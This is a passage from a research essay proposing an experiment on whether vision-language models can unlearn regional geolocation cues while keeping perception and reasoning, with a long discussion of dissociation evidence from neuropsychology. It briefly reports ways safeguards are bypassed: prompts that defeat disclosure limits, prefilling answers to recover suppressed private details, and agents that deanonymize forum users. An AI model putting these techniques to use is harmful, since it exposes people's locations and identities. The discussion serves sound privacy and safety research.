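Limits on disclosure have one clear advantage over unlearning, because they can vary from photo to photo. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, list disaster response, navigation and geography teaching among the benefits of geolocation. A model with a good limit could help locate a flooded road and decline to locate a private home. Unlearning can't make this distinction, because the same bollard could stand beside both.

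Their main weakness is that the knowledge stays in the weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the steering. Users of closed models can look for prompts that get around the limit, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports prompts that raised the response rate to 100%.

Unlearning would hold up better against both if it actually removed the knowledge and brief retraining didn't restore it. But it would protect only against inferences that depend on the forgotten cues. In the first example, a user who got past every limit could still get the answer Austria, with 92.3% confidence, from a model that had forgotten the bollard.

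A developer could combine the two, using a limit to handle ordinary requests and unlearning to reduce what someone could learn by getting around the limit. Unlearning would add little unless it removed enough cues to make the remaining evidence weak, and the model would then also be much worse at locating the flooded road.

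## How could the experiment be run?

The experiment has to test directly whether the model still links a cue to its region, then check what else the model lost. Asking where whole photos were taken is a poor test, because the other cues in a photo usually reveal the country. The design below is a proposal, although most of its parts come from published work on making models forget people, authors and other facts.

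The model has to be open-weight, so that anyone can download and change it. Qwen3-VL-8B is a sensible choice because Liu and colleagues have already run four unlearning methods on it with two to four GPUs, which a university lab could afford. They also tested the 32-billion-parameter version, so researchers could repeat the experiment on a larger model.

The experiment would target Austria and the former Yugoslav countries as one region because they share the black-capped bollard. If Austria alone were the target, training the model to keep the bollard's link to Slovenia might restore its link to Austria.

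### Step one: find cues the model already knows

A small model may not know many regional cues even before unlearning. In Talreja and colleagues' tests, for example, small open-weight models gave explanations that had little in common with the experts'. If a model never knew a cue, a low score after unlearning doesn't show that unlearning removed it.

Candidate cues would come from the experts' explanations in GeoRC and from Luo and colleagues' guidebook, which covers 102 countries and over 13 types of cue, with an average of about 38 sentences per country. The guidebook includes cues specific enough to test, such as Thailand's white wooden sign posts with a black base. Some of its other cues are too vague to use, such as the observation that many Thai houses look fairly affluent.

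For each candidate cue, the researchers would crop 20 photos to show only the object and ask the model which of four regions it comes from. They would also describe the object in words and ask the same question. A cue would stay in the experiment only if the model passed both tests. Liu and colleagues screened their targets in a similar way.

A model that guesses among four options gets 5 out of 20 right on average, and gets at least 10 right 1.4% of the time. If the model knew none of 300 candidate cues and the pass mark were 10, about four cues would pass the image test by luck.

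A model may know a cue in a crop but ignore it in a full scene. To check this, the researchers could replace the bollard in a photo with an invented design that no country uses, and calculate:

cue effect = log(odds of the target region with the real bollard / odds with the invented one)

If the swap reduces the odds from 6:1 to 2:1, the cue effect is log 3, or about 1.1. After successful unlearning, the effect should be close to zero, even if the hills and houses still lead the model to answer Austria. Swapping in a German bollard would be a worse test, because the model should still know that German bollards suggest Germany. The photos should come from phones rather than Street View, so that the model can't identify the country from the camera car.

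### Step two: decide what the model should lose and keep

If, for example, 60 cues pass, the forget set would contain photos and written descriptions of all 60, with questions about where a given bollard stands and which bollards a given region uses. The test would use new photos and new wordings. Rewording matters because after Liu and colleagues used NPO with images, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 45.2% of the original image questions correctly but 53.8% of the paraphrased ones.

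The retain sets would cover abilities at different distances from the target:

| Retain set | Example |
|---|---|
| Same types of cue elsewhere | Are these road-edge dashes Norwegian or Swedish? |
| Other facts about the region | What is the capital of Slovenia? |
| Recognition of the same objects | What colour is the cap on this bollard? |
| Inferences that aren't about place | In which season did someone take this photo? |
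| General benchmarks | Reading text, interpreting charts, solving maths problems |

Distance from the forget set matters because unlearning tends to do the most damage to knowledge close to what is removed. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how close each retained example was to the forget set in a language model's internal vectors. After unlearning, the model's performance fell more on the closer examples.

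The researchers should measure these distances in the original model too, because the order in the table is a guess. The question about the cap's colour may be the closest to a question about Austria, despite its different subject, because both use the same photo.

Researchers should also keep part of each retain set out of training. Otherwise, a good score might show only that the model had been trained on those questions. *SALMUBench* (Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez, 2026) takes this precaution when testing whether CLIP can be made to forget private details about invented people. The unlearning method is given only the material to forget. One held-out set contains other facts about some of the same people, and another contains people who don't appear in that material. In these tests, current methods either forgot too little or erased more than intended. For bollards, the equivalent held-out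 sets would be other facts about Austria and cues from countries that appear nowhere in the unlearning data.

The experiment should report the score on each general benchmark separately, because an average can hide a large loss on one of them. When Liu and colleagues used gradient ascent on text, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MME barely changed, but its score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 74.3% to 68.5%.

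### Inferences that aren't about place

Working out when a photo was taken is a good comparison task for working out where. To date a street scene to the 1970s, a model has to notice the cars and clothes, link them to a period and combine the evidence. A model that has lost only its knowledge of regional cues should still manage this.

For seasons, the researchers could use the *TimeSpot* benchmark (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,455 photos from 80 countries. Each photo is labeled with its season, month, time of day and country, so the same photo can test inferences about both time and place. The benchmark largely avoids landmarks and readable text.

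Time of day would be a poor choice because even the best model got it right only 33.7% of the time, which leaves little room for accuracy to fall. Naming the month depends on location, since snow suggests January in Austria but July in Chile. A model could therefore get worse at it simply because it can no longer identify the country. Identifying the visible season depends less on knowing the country.

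For the task of identifying a photo's decade, *A Matter of Time* (Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer, 2025) provides over 10,000 images with known dates. *Can Vision-Language Models be a Good Guesser?* (2023) introduced WikiTiLo, a smaller dataset whose photos are balanced geographically. This balance is useful because if most of the older photos came from a few countries, a model could guess the date from the place.

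### Step three: add controls

If the model gets worse at dating photos after it forgets the regional cues, the reason might be that cue knowledge and reasoning are intertwined, or that any unlearning would make the model worse at this task.

To test whether unlearning in general makes the model worse at dating photos, the researchers would make another copy forget the same number of unrelated facts, such as which musician released the album in a picture. These facts should be about as familiar to the model as the regional cues, and the unlearning should continue until the copy has forgotten a similar share of them. If both copies get equally worse, the loss is a general effect of unlearning.

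For comparison, a third copy would learn to refuse questions about the target cues. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) taught a small LLaVA model private details about invented people, then trained it to refuse questions about some of them. Its answers contained only 6.9% of the private keywords, compared with 13.3% for a model that had never learned those details. But on a test based on the probabilities of the least likely words in its answers, it scored 64.2, compared with 12.3 for the other model. This suggests that a model can retain knowledge that its answers no longer reveal.

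The refusing model had evidently kept much of the knowledge. The refusal copy in the bollard experiment would therefore show whether the tests can detect suppression. If the copy passes, the tests are too weak to show that any other method has removed the knowledge.

### How TOFU uses invented facts

The best comparison would be with a model that never knew the cues. Maini and colleagues could train an equivalent model for TOFU because they had invented the benchmark's facts.

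GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of the 200 fictional authors. One copy of a language model was trained on all 200, then made to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Another copy, called the retain model, was trained only on the authors the first copy was meant to remember. Because the facts about these authors appear nowhere else, the retain model shows how a perfectly unlearned model should behave.

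To compare the two copies, they calculate a truth ratio for each question about the forgotten authors:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the right answer

The right answer is a paraphrase of the one in the training data, so memorizing the exact wording doesn't count as learning the fact. If the model has learned the fact, the ratio should be well below 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two copies' ratios by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. A small p-value means that the unlearned model still differs detectably from the one that never learned the facts.

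Maini and colleagues tried four basic methods, and none passed when the model had to forget only two authors. With more authors to forget, some models passed, but by then they were unusable.

### An invented country

Researchers could invent a country, Sarovia, and give it a few dozen visual cues that no real country uses, including a bollard and a road-line pattern. They would edit these cues into photos of ordinary roads around the world, so that the model couldn't identify Sarovia from the scenery.

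One copy of the model would learn from questions that link the cues to Sarovia. A second copy would see the same photos, but with questions only about what the objects look like, so it could describe a Sarovian bollard without having learned which country it comes from. After the first copy unlearns Sarovia's cues, its answers should match the second copy's. Both copies would also learn the cues of another invented country, which they should keep.

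The researchers would have to choose the cues deliberately. In Maini and colleagues' first attempt, GPT-4 gave most of the fictional authors birth years in the 1970s and kept using words such as "tides" and "shadows" in their book titles. An image generator with similar habits might make everything in Sarovia look vaguely Alpine, which would let the model guess the answers. Asking the model the questions before training it on Sarovia would reveal this. Ma and colleagues ran this check on their invented people, and the model's answers matched only 3.4% of the keywords.

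The first copy also has to learn the cues properly. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, found that models trained on two existing benchmarks, including Ma and colleagues' dataset, often failed to learn the invented people's details. Ma and colleagues reported much better learning, with an AI judge scoring their models above 80 out of 100. The problem may therefore depend on the model and on how strictly researchers mark its answers.

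Kwon and colleagues used about 100 varied images and 100 questions per person. Learning worked best when 70% of the questions gave the person's name and the rest required the model to recognise the face. For Sarovia, most questions could both show the bollard and describe it in words, while the rest could show it without a description.

A method that works on Sarovia might not work on Austria, because recently taught facts may be easier to remove, as Deeb and Roger found. It would still have to pass the tests on real cues, though a method that fails on Sarovia would probably fail on Austria too.

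A more realistic control would include Sarovia in the original training. Selvas-Sala and colleagues did this with their invented people by training two CLIP models from scratch on about 400 million image-caption pairs and adding 60,000 pairs about the invented people for only one of them. Training took about 65 hours on 128 high-end GPUs, which would be too expensive for most labs. CLIP also includes only the image and text encoders, so the researchers would still need to train a full vision-language model.

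### Step four: test what remains

The open-book test would follow the one Peng and colleagues ran with text, but the prompt would contain a photo and several guidebook entries, only one of which describes the bollard in the photo.

If the unlearning method trains on guidebook entries to protect this ability, the test should use cues whose entries were not in that training. A model that succeeds only when given the entries has lost the fact but can still reason with it. If it fails even when given them, the researchers should ask it to describe the bollard. A wrong description suggests damaged perception, while a correct one suggests that the model has trouble reading the entry or reasoning with it.

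Some of the guidebook entries should be false. If the prompt states that black-capped bollards stand in Portugal and asks the model to rely on the guidebook, a model that uses the prompt should move its answer towards Portugal. A model that still answers Austria may be recalling the original fact or relying on the scenery. Cropping the image to the bollard would remove most of the scenery.

The relearning test distinguishes removal from suppression. The researchers would retrain the unlearned model on 48 of the 60 cues and test it on the other 12, then repeat this with different groups of 12 until they had held out every cue once.

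All 60 cues belong to the same region, so retraining might teach the model to answer "Austria or the former Yugoslavia" to everything, which would look like a full recovery. To prevent this, each question should show four bollards or four road markings and ask which one belongs to the target region. Always naming the region wouldn't help, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The Sarovia experiment can check whether this works. If a copy that never learned the links is retrained on some of the cues, it should not improve on the held-out ones. Deeb and Roger ran this check with their invented birthdays, and a model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% on multiple-choice questions. They also tried six learning rates, because knowledge that doesn't return in one retraining run may return in another.

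With only 60 cues, the margin of error on the share recovered could be as large as 13 percentage points. The experiment could distinguish 30% recovery from 80%, but not 30% from 40%.

### How selective was the removal?

The selectivity ratio compares what the model was supposed to lose with what it lost by accident:

selectivity ratio = target loss / collateral loss

Each loss is the drop in accuracy in percentage points. Liu and colleagues don't report this ratio, but their results for Qwen3-VL-8B provide the numbers. Here the collateral loss is the drop on facts about related people, places and things, and both the unlearning and the test used images:

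| Method | Target loss | Collateral loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 30.2 | 19.3 | 1.6 |
| NPO, all weights | 37.4 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Refusal training, LoRA | 22.1 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| DPO, LoRA | 15.5 | 2.9 | 5.3 |

LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, while DPO trains the model to prefer a false statement to the true one. DPO with LoRA has the best ratio in this table, but it also removed the least knowledge. The ratio can look good even when a method does very little, so the researchers should save each model at several points in training and compare methods at the same target loss.

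The ratio also becomes unstable when the collateral loss is small. If the target loss is 40 points, a collateral loss of 1 point gives a ratio of 40, and a loss of half a point gives 80. Both losses should always be reported with the ratio.

This table shows what the results might look like. **All the numbers are invented.** They are percentages of correct answers, and a refusal counts as wrong.

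| Test | Original model | Cues unlearned | Unrelated facts unlearned | Trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target cues | 80 | 32 | 79 | 3 |
| Target cues, open book | 90 | 87 | 89 | 20 |
| Held-out target cues after retraining | 81 | 38 | 80 | 78 |
| Same types of cue elsewhere | 76 | 68 | 75 | 60 |
| Other facts about the region | 84 | 80 | 83 | 66 |
| Recognition of the same objects | 92 | 90 | 91 | 85 |
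| Season and decade | 70 | 69 | 69 | 68 |
| General benchmarks | 75 | 74 | 74 | 74 |

In this example, unlearning the cues causes a target loss of 48 points and an average collateral loss of 3.2 points, for a ratio of 15. For the same types of cue elsewhere, the ratio is 6. The model also gets one point worse at seasons and decades, but that loss isn't specific to regional cues, because the copy that unlearned unrelated facts also gets one point worse.

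*Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (2026) uses a different measure, Specificity, which divides the unlearned model's average score on three general benchmarks by the original model's. With the invented general scores, Specificity would be 74/75, or 98.7%, and would not reflect the 8-point loss on other countries' cues. The paper also reports how often the model answers retained questions instead of refusing, which would help to separate refusals from wrong answers here.

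Accuracy can also hide what the model knows about answers it doesn't choose. Kwon and colleagues' Exposure score addresses this by ranking the right answer among all the candidates:

Exposure = 100 × (number of candidates − rank) / (number of candidates − 1)

The score is 100 if the model ranks the right answer as most likely and 0 if it ranks it as least likely. Kwon and colleagues treat lower scores as better forgetting. But a model that ranks Sarovia last every time it is shown a Sarovian bollard can still recognise the bollard and has learned to avoid the answer. The target should be the score of the copy that never learned the link.

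### How many questions are enough?

Small losses are easy to miss. According to *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

Suppose the original model gets 70% of the season and decade questions right, and the researchers want to detect a drop to 68%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction and want an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formulas below. If the two models answer different questions, each needs:

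n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.02² ≈ 8,200 questions

This uses the variance at 70% for both models. Using 68% for the unlearned model raises the number to about 8,400.

A paired test, in which both models answer the same questions, needs far fewer. Most questions are either easy or hard for both models, and only those where one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. Suppose this happens for 6% of questions: 4% go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, for a net drop of two points. Then:

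n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 1,200 questions

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general formula that also allows for several answers to each question. TimeSpot's 1,455 photos would be enough for the paired test but not for the unpaired one. However, the 6% is an assumption. If unlearning switched 20% of the answers between right and wrong, the paired test would need about 3,900 questions, so the researchers should run a small pilot first.

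Several questions about the same photo don't count as independent evidence, because a model that misreads the photo may get all of them wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem with several paraphrases of one question by resampling whole questions to estimate the error. The bollard experiment would resample whole photos, and whole cues when testing the target knowledge.

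Failing to detect a loss doesn't prove there was none. The researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would tolerate, such as two points, and only claim that an ability survived if the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. With 1,200 paired questions and the same 6% of changed answers, the 95% interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the estimate. If unlearning did no harm, the interval would exclude a two-point loss about 80% of the time.

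*A Calibrated Instrument* also describes two checks that would suit this experiment, both from an earlier method that it adapts. The first compares two sets of answers from the same model, and the test should find no difference. The second uses a model with a known change, and the test should detect it. A copy with slightly damaged weights would work here.

Testing several retain sets and several methods would produce a few apparent losses by chance, so the researchers should correct for the number of comparisons. When *evalci*'s developers did this for a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

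Unlearning the same cues with a different random seed might damage different abilities, so the researchers should run each condition at least three times with different seeds and report how much the results vary. Adding more questions would not measure this variation.

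## What would success or collateral loss show?

If the experiment succeeds, the model will no longer be able to identify where black-capped bollards are used, but it will still describe them accurately and reason as well as before. This might suggest that the model stored its knowledge of regional cues separately from its ability to see and reason. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which one ability falls and another does not, a dissociation. They draw the same kind of inference from what people lose after brain damage, but they have argued for decades about when it is valid.

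### Why is a single dissociation weak evidence?

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the problem to a 1955 paper by Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to both temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If a patient can still tell them apart by touch, the two abilities may depend on different parts of the brain, or they may share a part and sight may be more vulnerable to damage. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee, who may be able to walk but not run, although both use the knee.

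This problem is serious for facts about bollards, which are probably among the first things a model would lose under any kind of damage. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a small neural network on regular patterns and arbitrary exceptions, and presented some items 20 times as often as others. When he removed connections, the network lost the rare, arbitrary items first. The link between a black cap and Austria is also rare and arbitrary, whereas a model learns what posts look like from a vast number of photos. A crude edit that slightly weakened the whole model could therefore remove the bollard facts and leave the scene descriptions intact.

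The retain set's questions about other countries' cues help check for general damage to the model, because those facts are just as rare and arbitrary as the targeted ones. If the model keeps them, general damage is a poor explanation for why it lost the targeted ones.

A double dissociation is stronger evidence. It requires one patient who has lost the first ability but kept the second, and another with the opposite pattern. Davies gives the example of two patients known as HM and KF. After brain surgery, HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Under the leading theory at the time, memories reached long-term storage through short-term memory, so KF's pattern should have been impossible. If one task were simply harder than the other, that could explain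 either patient's results, but it could not easily explain both.

Opposite patterns aren't always enough, however. Suppose researchers damage two copies of a model to different degrees and get these results (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Describes scenes correctly | Links cues to regions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A, light damage | 85% | 60% |
| Copy B, heavy damage | 20% | 35% |

Copy A is better at describing than linking, and copy B is better at linking than describing, but copy A beats copy B at both tasks. A single shared system could produce this if light damage barely affects describing and heavier damage severely impairs it, while linking declines steadily. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice pointed out that ruling this out requires the scores to cross over, with A better than B at describing and B better than A at linking.

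To complete a double dissociation, researchers would need a copy of the model that has lost scene understanding but kept the cue associations. This is hard with photos, because a model normally has to detect a bollard before it can link it to Austria. If a copy that couldn't describe the bollard still used it to answer Austria, the link would seem not to depend on anything the model can put into words. It would be easier to test reasoning, by trying to make a copy that keeps the link between each cue and the places it occurs but can't combine cues to rule out countries.

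This second copy matters for the scientific question of whether knowledge and reasoning use different mechanisms. A developer who only wants to remove the cues doesn't need it.

### Can a double dissociation occur without separate parts?

Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that two abilities use separate parts. Plaut (1995) showed this in *Double dissociation without modularity*, using a neural network that reads words aloud by way of their meaning.

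Bullinaria describes a network that learned 40 words, each with a meaning made up of active features. Concrete words had more of these features than abstract words. "Clean-up" units helped the network settle on a word's exact meaning. Removing connections that led from the letters mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete ones. Patients show both patterns. One read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete words, and another read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract words.

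No part of the network handled only one kind of word, but concrete words, which have richer meanings, relied more on the clean-up units. Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the dispute is mostly about whether to call the two damaged places "modules", a word he would rather avoid. He also found that very small networks can produce double dissociations that disappear in larger ones, because in a small network a single unit can act as a module.

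Malharin and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler design that had only letters, meanings, and the connections between and within them. They made 100 copies and randomly removed 10% to 80% of the connections. When the removed connections ran from letters to meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but some showed the reverse. Removing connections among the meanings almost always harmed performance on concrete words more. The two sets of connections had therefore partly specialised during training, although nobody had designed them to.

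Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, offer a different explanation for opposite patterns. Damage to a single system produces a bell curve of results, and the apparent double dissociations are its two ends. The same could happen with unlearning, so if a lab tries 50 combinations of methods and settings, the cleanest result may be partly luck.

A vision-language model could resemble Plaut's network, with cue associations and scene descriptions relying on the same weights to different degrees. Clean removal would then show that the model can lose the cue associations and still describe scenes, but not that it ever stored a list of facts about bollards. Davies answers this kind of objection by arguing that dissociations were only ever meant to support the theory that best explains them, not to prove it, and that other evidence can change which theory that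 is.

Unlearning also differs from brain damage in ways that make a dissociation less surprising. Neuropsychologists assume that an injury can remove components of the mind but not add any. Unlearning is further training, so it can add something, such as a tendency to avoid an answer. It also trains the model towards a dissociation, because the loss function rewards failure on the forget set and success on the retain set.

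A clean result for bollards would show that researchers can separate cue associations from other abilities, but not that they were separate before training. The training itself may create the separation. Kawamura and colleagues' method, for example, pushed CLIP's vectors for sketches and photos apart so that the model could forget only one of them.

### How to read five possible results

The experiment could turn out in many ways, but five patterns cover most of them:

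| Result | Cue questions | Cue questions after retraining | Open-book test | Nearby knowledge | General reasoning | Country from full photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean removal | Fall | Stay low | Holds | Holds | Holds | Worse where the cue mattered |
| Suppression | Fall | Recover | Varies | Holds | Holds | Varies |
| Loss of nearby knowledge | Fall | Stay low | Holds | Falls | Holds | Worse |
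| Loss of reasoning | Fall | Stay low | Falls | Varies | Falls | Worse |
| Location still inferred | Fall | Stay low | Holds | Holds | Holds | Barely changes |

Clean removal would be the best evidence that cue associations are separable. The open-book test matters most here because it checks perception and reasoning together. However, the reasoning tests might be too easy to reveal a loss. Davies cites experiments by Karl Lashley in which rats got worse at running a complex maze after losing more than 15% of their cortex, but could still run a simple maze without trouble after losing up to 50%. The experiment should therefore include problems that the original model can barely solve.

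The knowledge might also survive in a form that no test detected. *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning* (2026), which presents a method for vision-language models, acknowledges that stronger prompts or unfamiliar combinations of images and text might still recover what the method removed.

We would learn very little about whether knowledge can be separated from reasoning if a model still had the knowledge and had only stopped stating it. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Output Suppression* how easily this can go unnoticed. They fine-tuned models not to reveal made-up names, addresses and phone numbers visible in images. Most methods seemed to work, but almost all the protection disappeared when the researchers supplied the first few words of the original model's answer and let the fine-tuned model continue. Fine-tuning had mainly changed the visual features in the last few layers,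 after the point where the models had extracted most of the private details.

The same method would be an easy way to test whether a model still links bollards to regions. Researchers could start the answer with "Bollards of this type stand in" and let the model complete it. Because this also invites the model to guess, they should compare its answers with those of a model that never learned the link.

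Cao and colleagues train the model until an image with private details produces internal features similar to those of the same image with the details masked. This goes beyond stopping the model from outputting the details and moves it towards no longer encoding them. Applied to bollards, the method would remove too much, because the model should still be able to recognize a bollard after losing the knowledge of which region it comes from.

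If knowledge returns after retraining, the method may still have removed part of it. Bullinaria notes that damaged neural networks often relearn quickly because the remaining connections hold information. Reporting a recovery rate is therefore more useful than labeling the knowledge "removed" or "suppressed".

If nearby knowledge disappears too, the interpretation depends on which knowledge is lost. A model that forgets which countries other bollards belong to, but can still describe them and reason about them, may store cue associations together. That would make it hard to remove just one, but would still support the idea that this knowledge is separate from perception and reasoning. If the model can no longer tell a black cap from a red one, that would support the view that the knowledge is not separate.

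Neither success nor collateral loss would be conclusive. In people, separate abilities may be lost together because they depend on neighbouring brain areas, and an edit may likewise change weights that serve separate purposes. The forget set may also have been too broad. Or the collateral loss may be suppression, as when names that UNDIAL was meant to keep came back after training on 200 unrelated pictures. Researchers should run the relearning test on accidental losses as well as intended ones.

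A general loss of reasoning may come from the removal method, so it would support the rival view less clearly than it appears to. R²MU, for example, largely preserved text models' reasoning when it included a protective loss term, but ruined it without that term. A researcher who had tried only the unprotected version might have concluded that the facts and the reasoning were inseparable. Damage to one narrow skill can also lower an average score, as damage to arithmetic could after curvature editing. A general decline in reasoning would be stronger evidence for the rival view if it appeared with several methods and several kinds of reasoning, and if removing unrelated facts didn't cause the same decline.

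The last possibility is that the model forgets the cues but still names the right country. This would support separability but offer little privacy. The likely reason is that other cues are enough to identify the country, but the model may never have relied on the bollard, as James Hays's account of whole-scene recognition would predict. Swapping in an invented bollard can help distinguish these explanations. If the swap considerably changed the original model's odds but doesn't change the edited model's, the model has lost a cue that it used. If the swap made little difference even to the original model, the removal was irrelevant to the answer.

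### Why does a failure prove less than a success?

A single clean success, replicated by other researchers, would show that narrow removal is possible, at least for those cues in that model. Nick Chater argues that even a single dissociation can count against a theory if models built on that theory have trouble producing it. One counterexample would refute the strongest form of the rival view, that any edit capable of removing cue associations must damage perception or reasoning, but not the weaker form, that such edits usually do damage.

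A failure has more possible causes. The method might be too crude, the forget set might leave out some of the countries or photo angles, or the model's knowledge and reasoning might be unusually entangled. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, ten methods did badly, but HFRU came close to making the model forget faces selectively. Anyone who had tested only those ten might have decided that the model couldn't forget selectively.

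Some invented numbers show how large the asymmetry could be. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that narrow removal is possible and that, if it is, each attempt has a 20% chance of success. After five independent failures, the probability that all five would fail even though removal is possible is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The researcher's confidence should fall to:

0.5 × 0.33 / (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5) ≈ 25%

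Five failures would halve the researcher's confidence, and one genuine success would raise it to nearly 100%. Twenty independent failures would reduce it to about 1%, but attempts with similar methods aren't independent, so they would reduce it less.

A failure is more informative when the same method succeeds on something else in the same model. If a method cleanly removed facts about musicians but repeatedly damaged perception when applied to bollards, the cause would more likely be the bollard cues or their forget set than the method or the model.

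### Is there a border between knowledge and reasoning?

One could object that the experiment wrongly assumes regional knowledge is separate from visual recognition and reasoning. Recognising a cue is a trained skill. A GeoGuessr expert notices the length of road-edge dashes because it has helped them identify countries, while most other people never look. A model may likewise have learned to distinguish two kinds of bollard partly because they occur in different places, so removing the link between bollard and place could also weaken its ability to tell them apart. Reasoning also depends on knowledge, since weighing a bollard against a roof as evidence requires some idea of how reliable each one is.

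The border also depends on what a developer wants to remove. *SIEVE* (2026), a method for removing private information, treats a person's date of birth as something to forget and their hobby as something to keep. *SIEVE* attributes this division to the dataset and the deletion request, not to the facts themselves. Similarly, a bollard's country is a target for removal only because someone chose it.

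A practical test can still work without a sharp border, as long as the intended loss is much larger than the accidental ones and the researchers set the limits in advance. In one of Shallice's examples, two patients have blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One can see something 9 degrees from the centre but not at 15 degrees, and the other has the reverse problem. The visual field is continuous between those two points, yet each patient has lost one area and kept the other.

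This reply works for deciding whether a removal is useful, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that knowledge and reasoning are different kinds of thing inside the model.

Researchers would still have to decide how to count borderline losses. Suppose an unlearned model can still see a bollard's cap well enough to answer "What colour is the cap?" correctly, but no longer mentions the bollard when asked to describe the road. A developer might accept that loss in a general assistant but not in a tool that checks roadside equipment.

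### Would the result carry over?

Success in one model might not apply to others. Neuropsychologists generalise from single patients by assuming that all healthy minds have the same basic structure. That assumption is unsafe for vision-language models, which differ in how they connect vision to language and in how early they identify what a picture shows.

Whether the result would apply to other unwanted inferences depends on how a model makes them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) studied what language models can infer about people from their online comments. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concludes that the writer lives in Melbourne because this way of turning at a junction is particularly common there. As with a bollard, the conclusion depends on one fact about a local convention, and without that fact there is little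 in the comment to indicate where the writer lives.

Staab and colleagues collected comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled what a person could infer about each writer, including their age, sex, income and location. They also rated each label's difficulty from 1 to 5. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels overall. Level 4 labels often required an internet search, for instance when someone mentioned a local drink, but tended to require less reasoning than level 3 labels. GPT-4 was more accurate at level 4 (84.2%) than at level 3 (77.9%).

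They then used a commercial tool to remove names, places, dates and similar details from the comments. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 52.6% at level 4 but only to 64.2% at level 3. Removing words from a comment and removing facts from a model both take away something that a lookup needs, though they are different operations. The result suggests that unlearning would also work better against lookups than against conclusions that a model can reach from general understanding. This evidence is weak, because only 66 of the original 1,184 labels were at level 4.

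More than half of those 66 labels were about location. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in Reddit photos that mostly didn't show people. About three-quarters of their labels for places were at the two highest levels of difficulty, compared with one of the 292 labels for sex, age and income. If these levels mean roughly what they do in Staab and colleagues' study, inferences about place rely unusually heavily on lookup. A success with bollards would then be better evidence about other clues to place than about clues to age or income.

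Some of the photos contain details that resemble regional cues. In one, GPT-4V recognised a Green Bay Packers logo on a dormitory room wall and concluded that the occupant was probably from Wisconsin. Unlearning the link between the team and the state might prevent this, but it would also stop the model from telling a football fan where the team plays. The model could still infer from the dormitory that the occupant is probably a young adult. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove the model's knowledge of what a dormitory is, which it needs for many harmless questions.

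Other inferences depend on combinations of details. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng et al., 2026) describes a photo that shows a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device. None of these identifies the patient on its own, but together they may leave only a few candidates. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) describes a system that infers traits such as health conditions and personality from sets of photos. A developer would struggle even to write a forget set for such inferences, because each detail is harmless on its own and the conclusion doesn't depend on any one association.

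Unlearning would help least when the system finds the facts as it works. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and had it identify the people behind pseudonymous profiles on Hacker News, a technology forum. They also built a version that picks out identifying details, searches a database for possible matches and reasons about the best candidates. Both systems can work without having learned anything about the person in advance, so their weights may contain no fact for a developer to remove.
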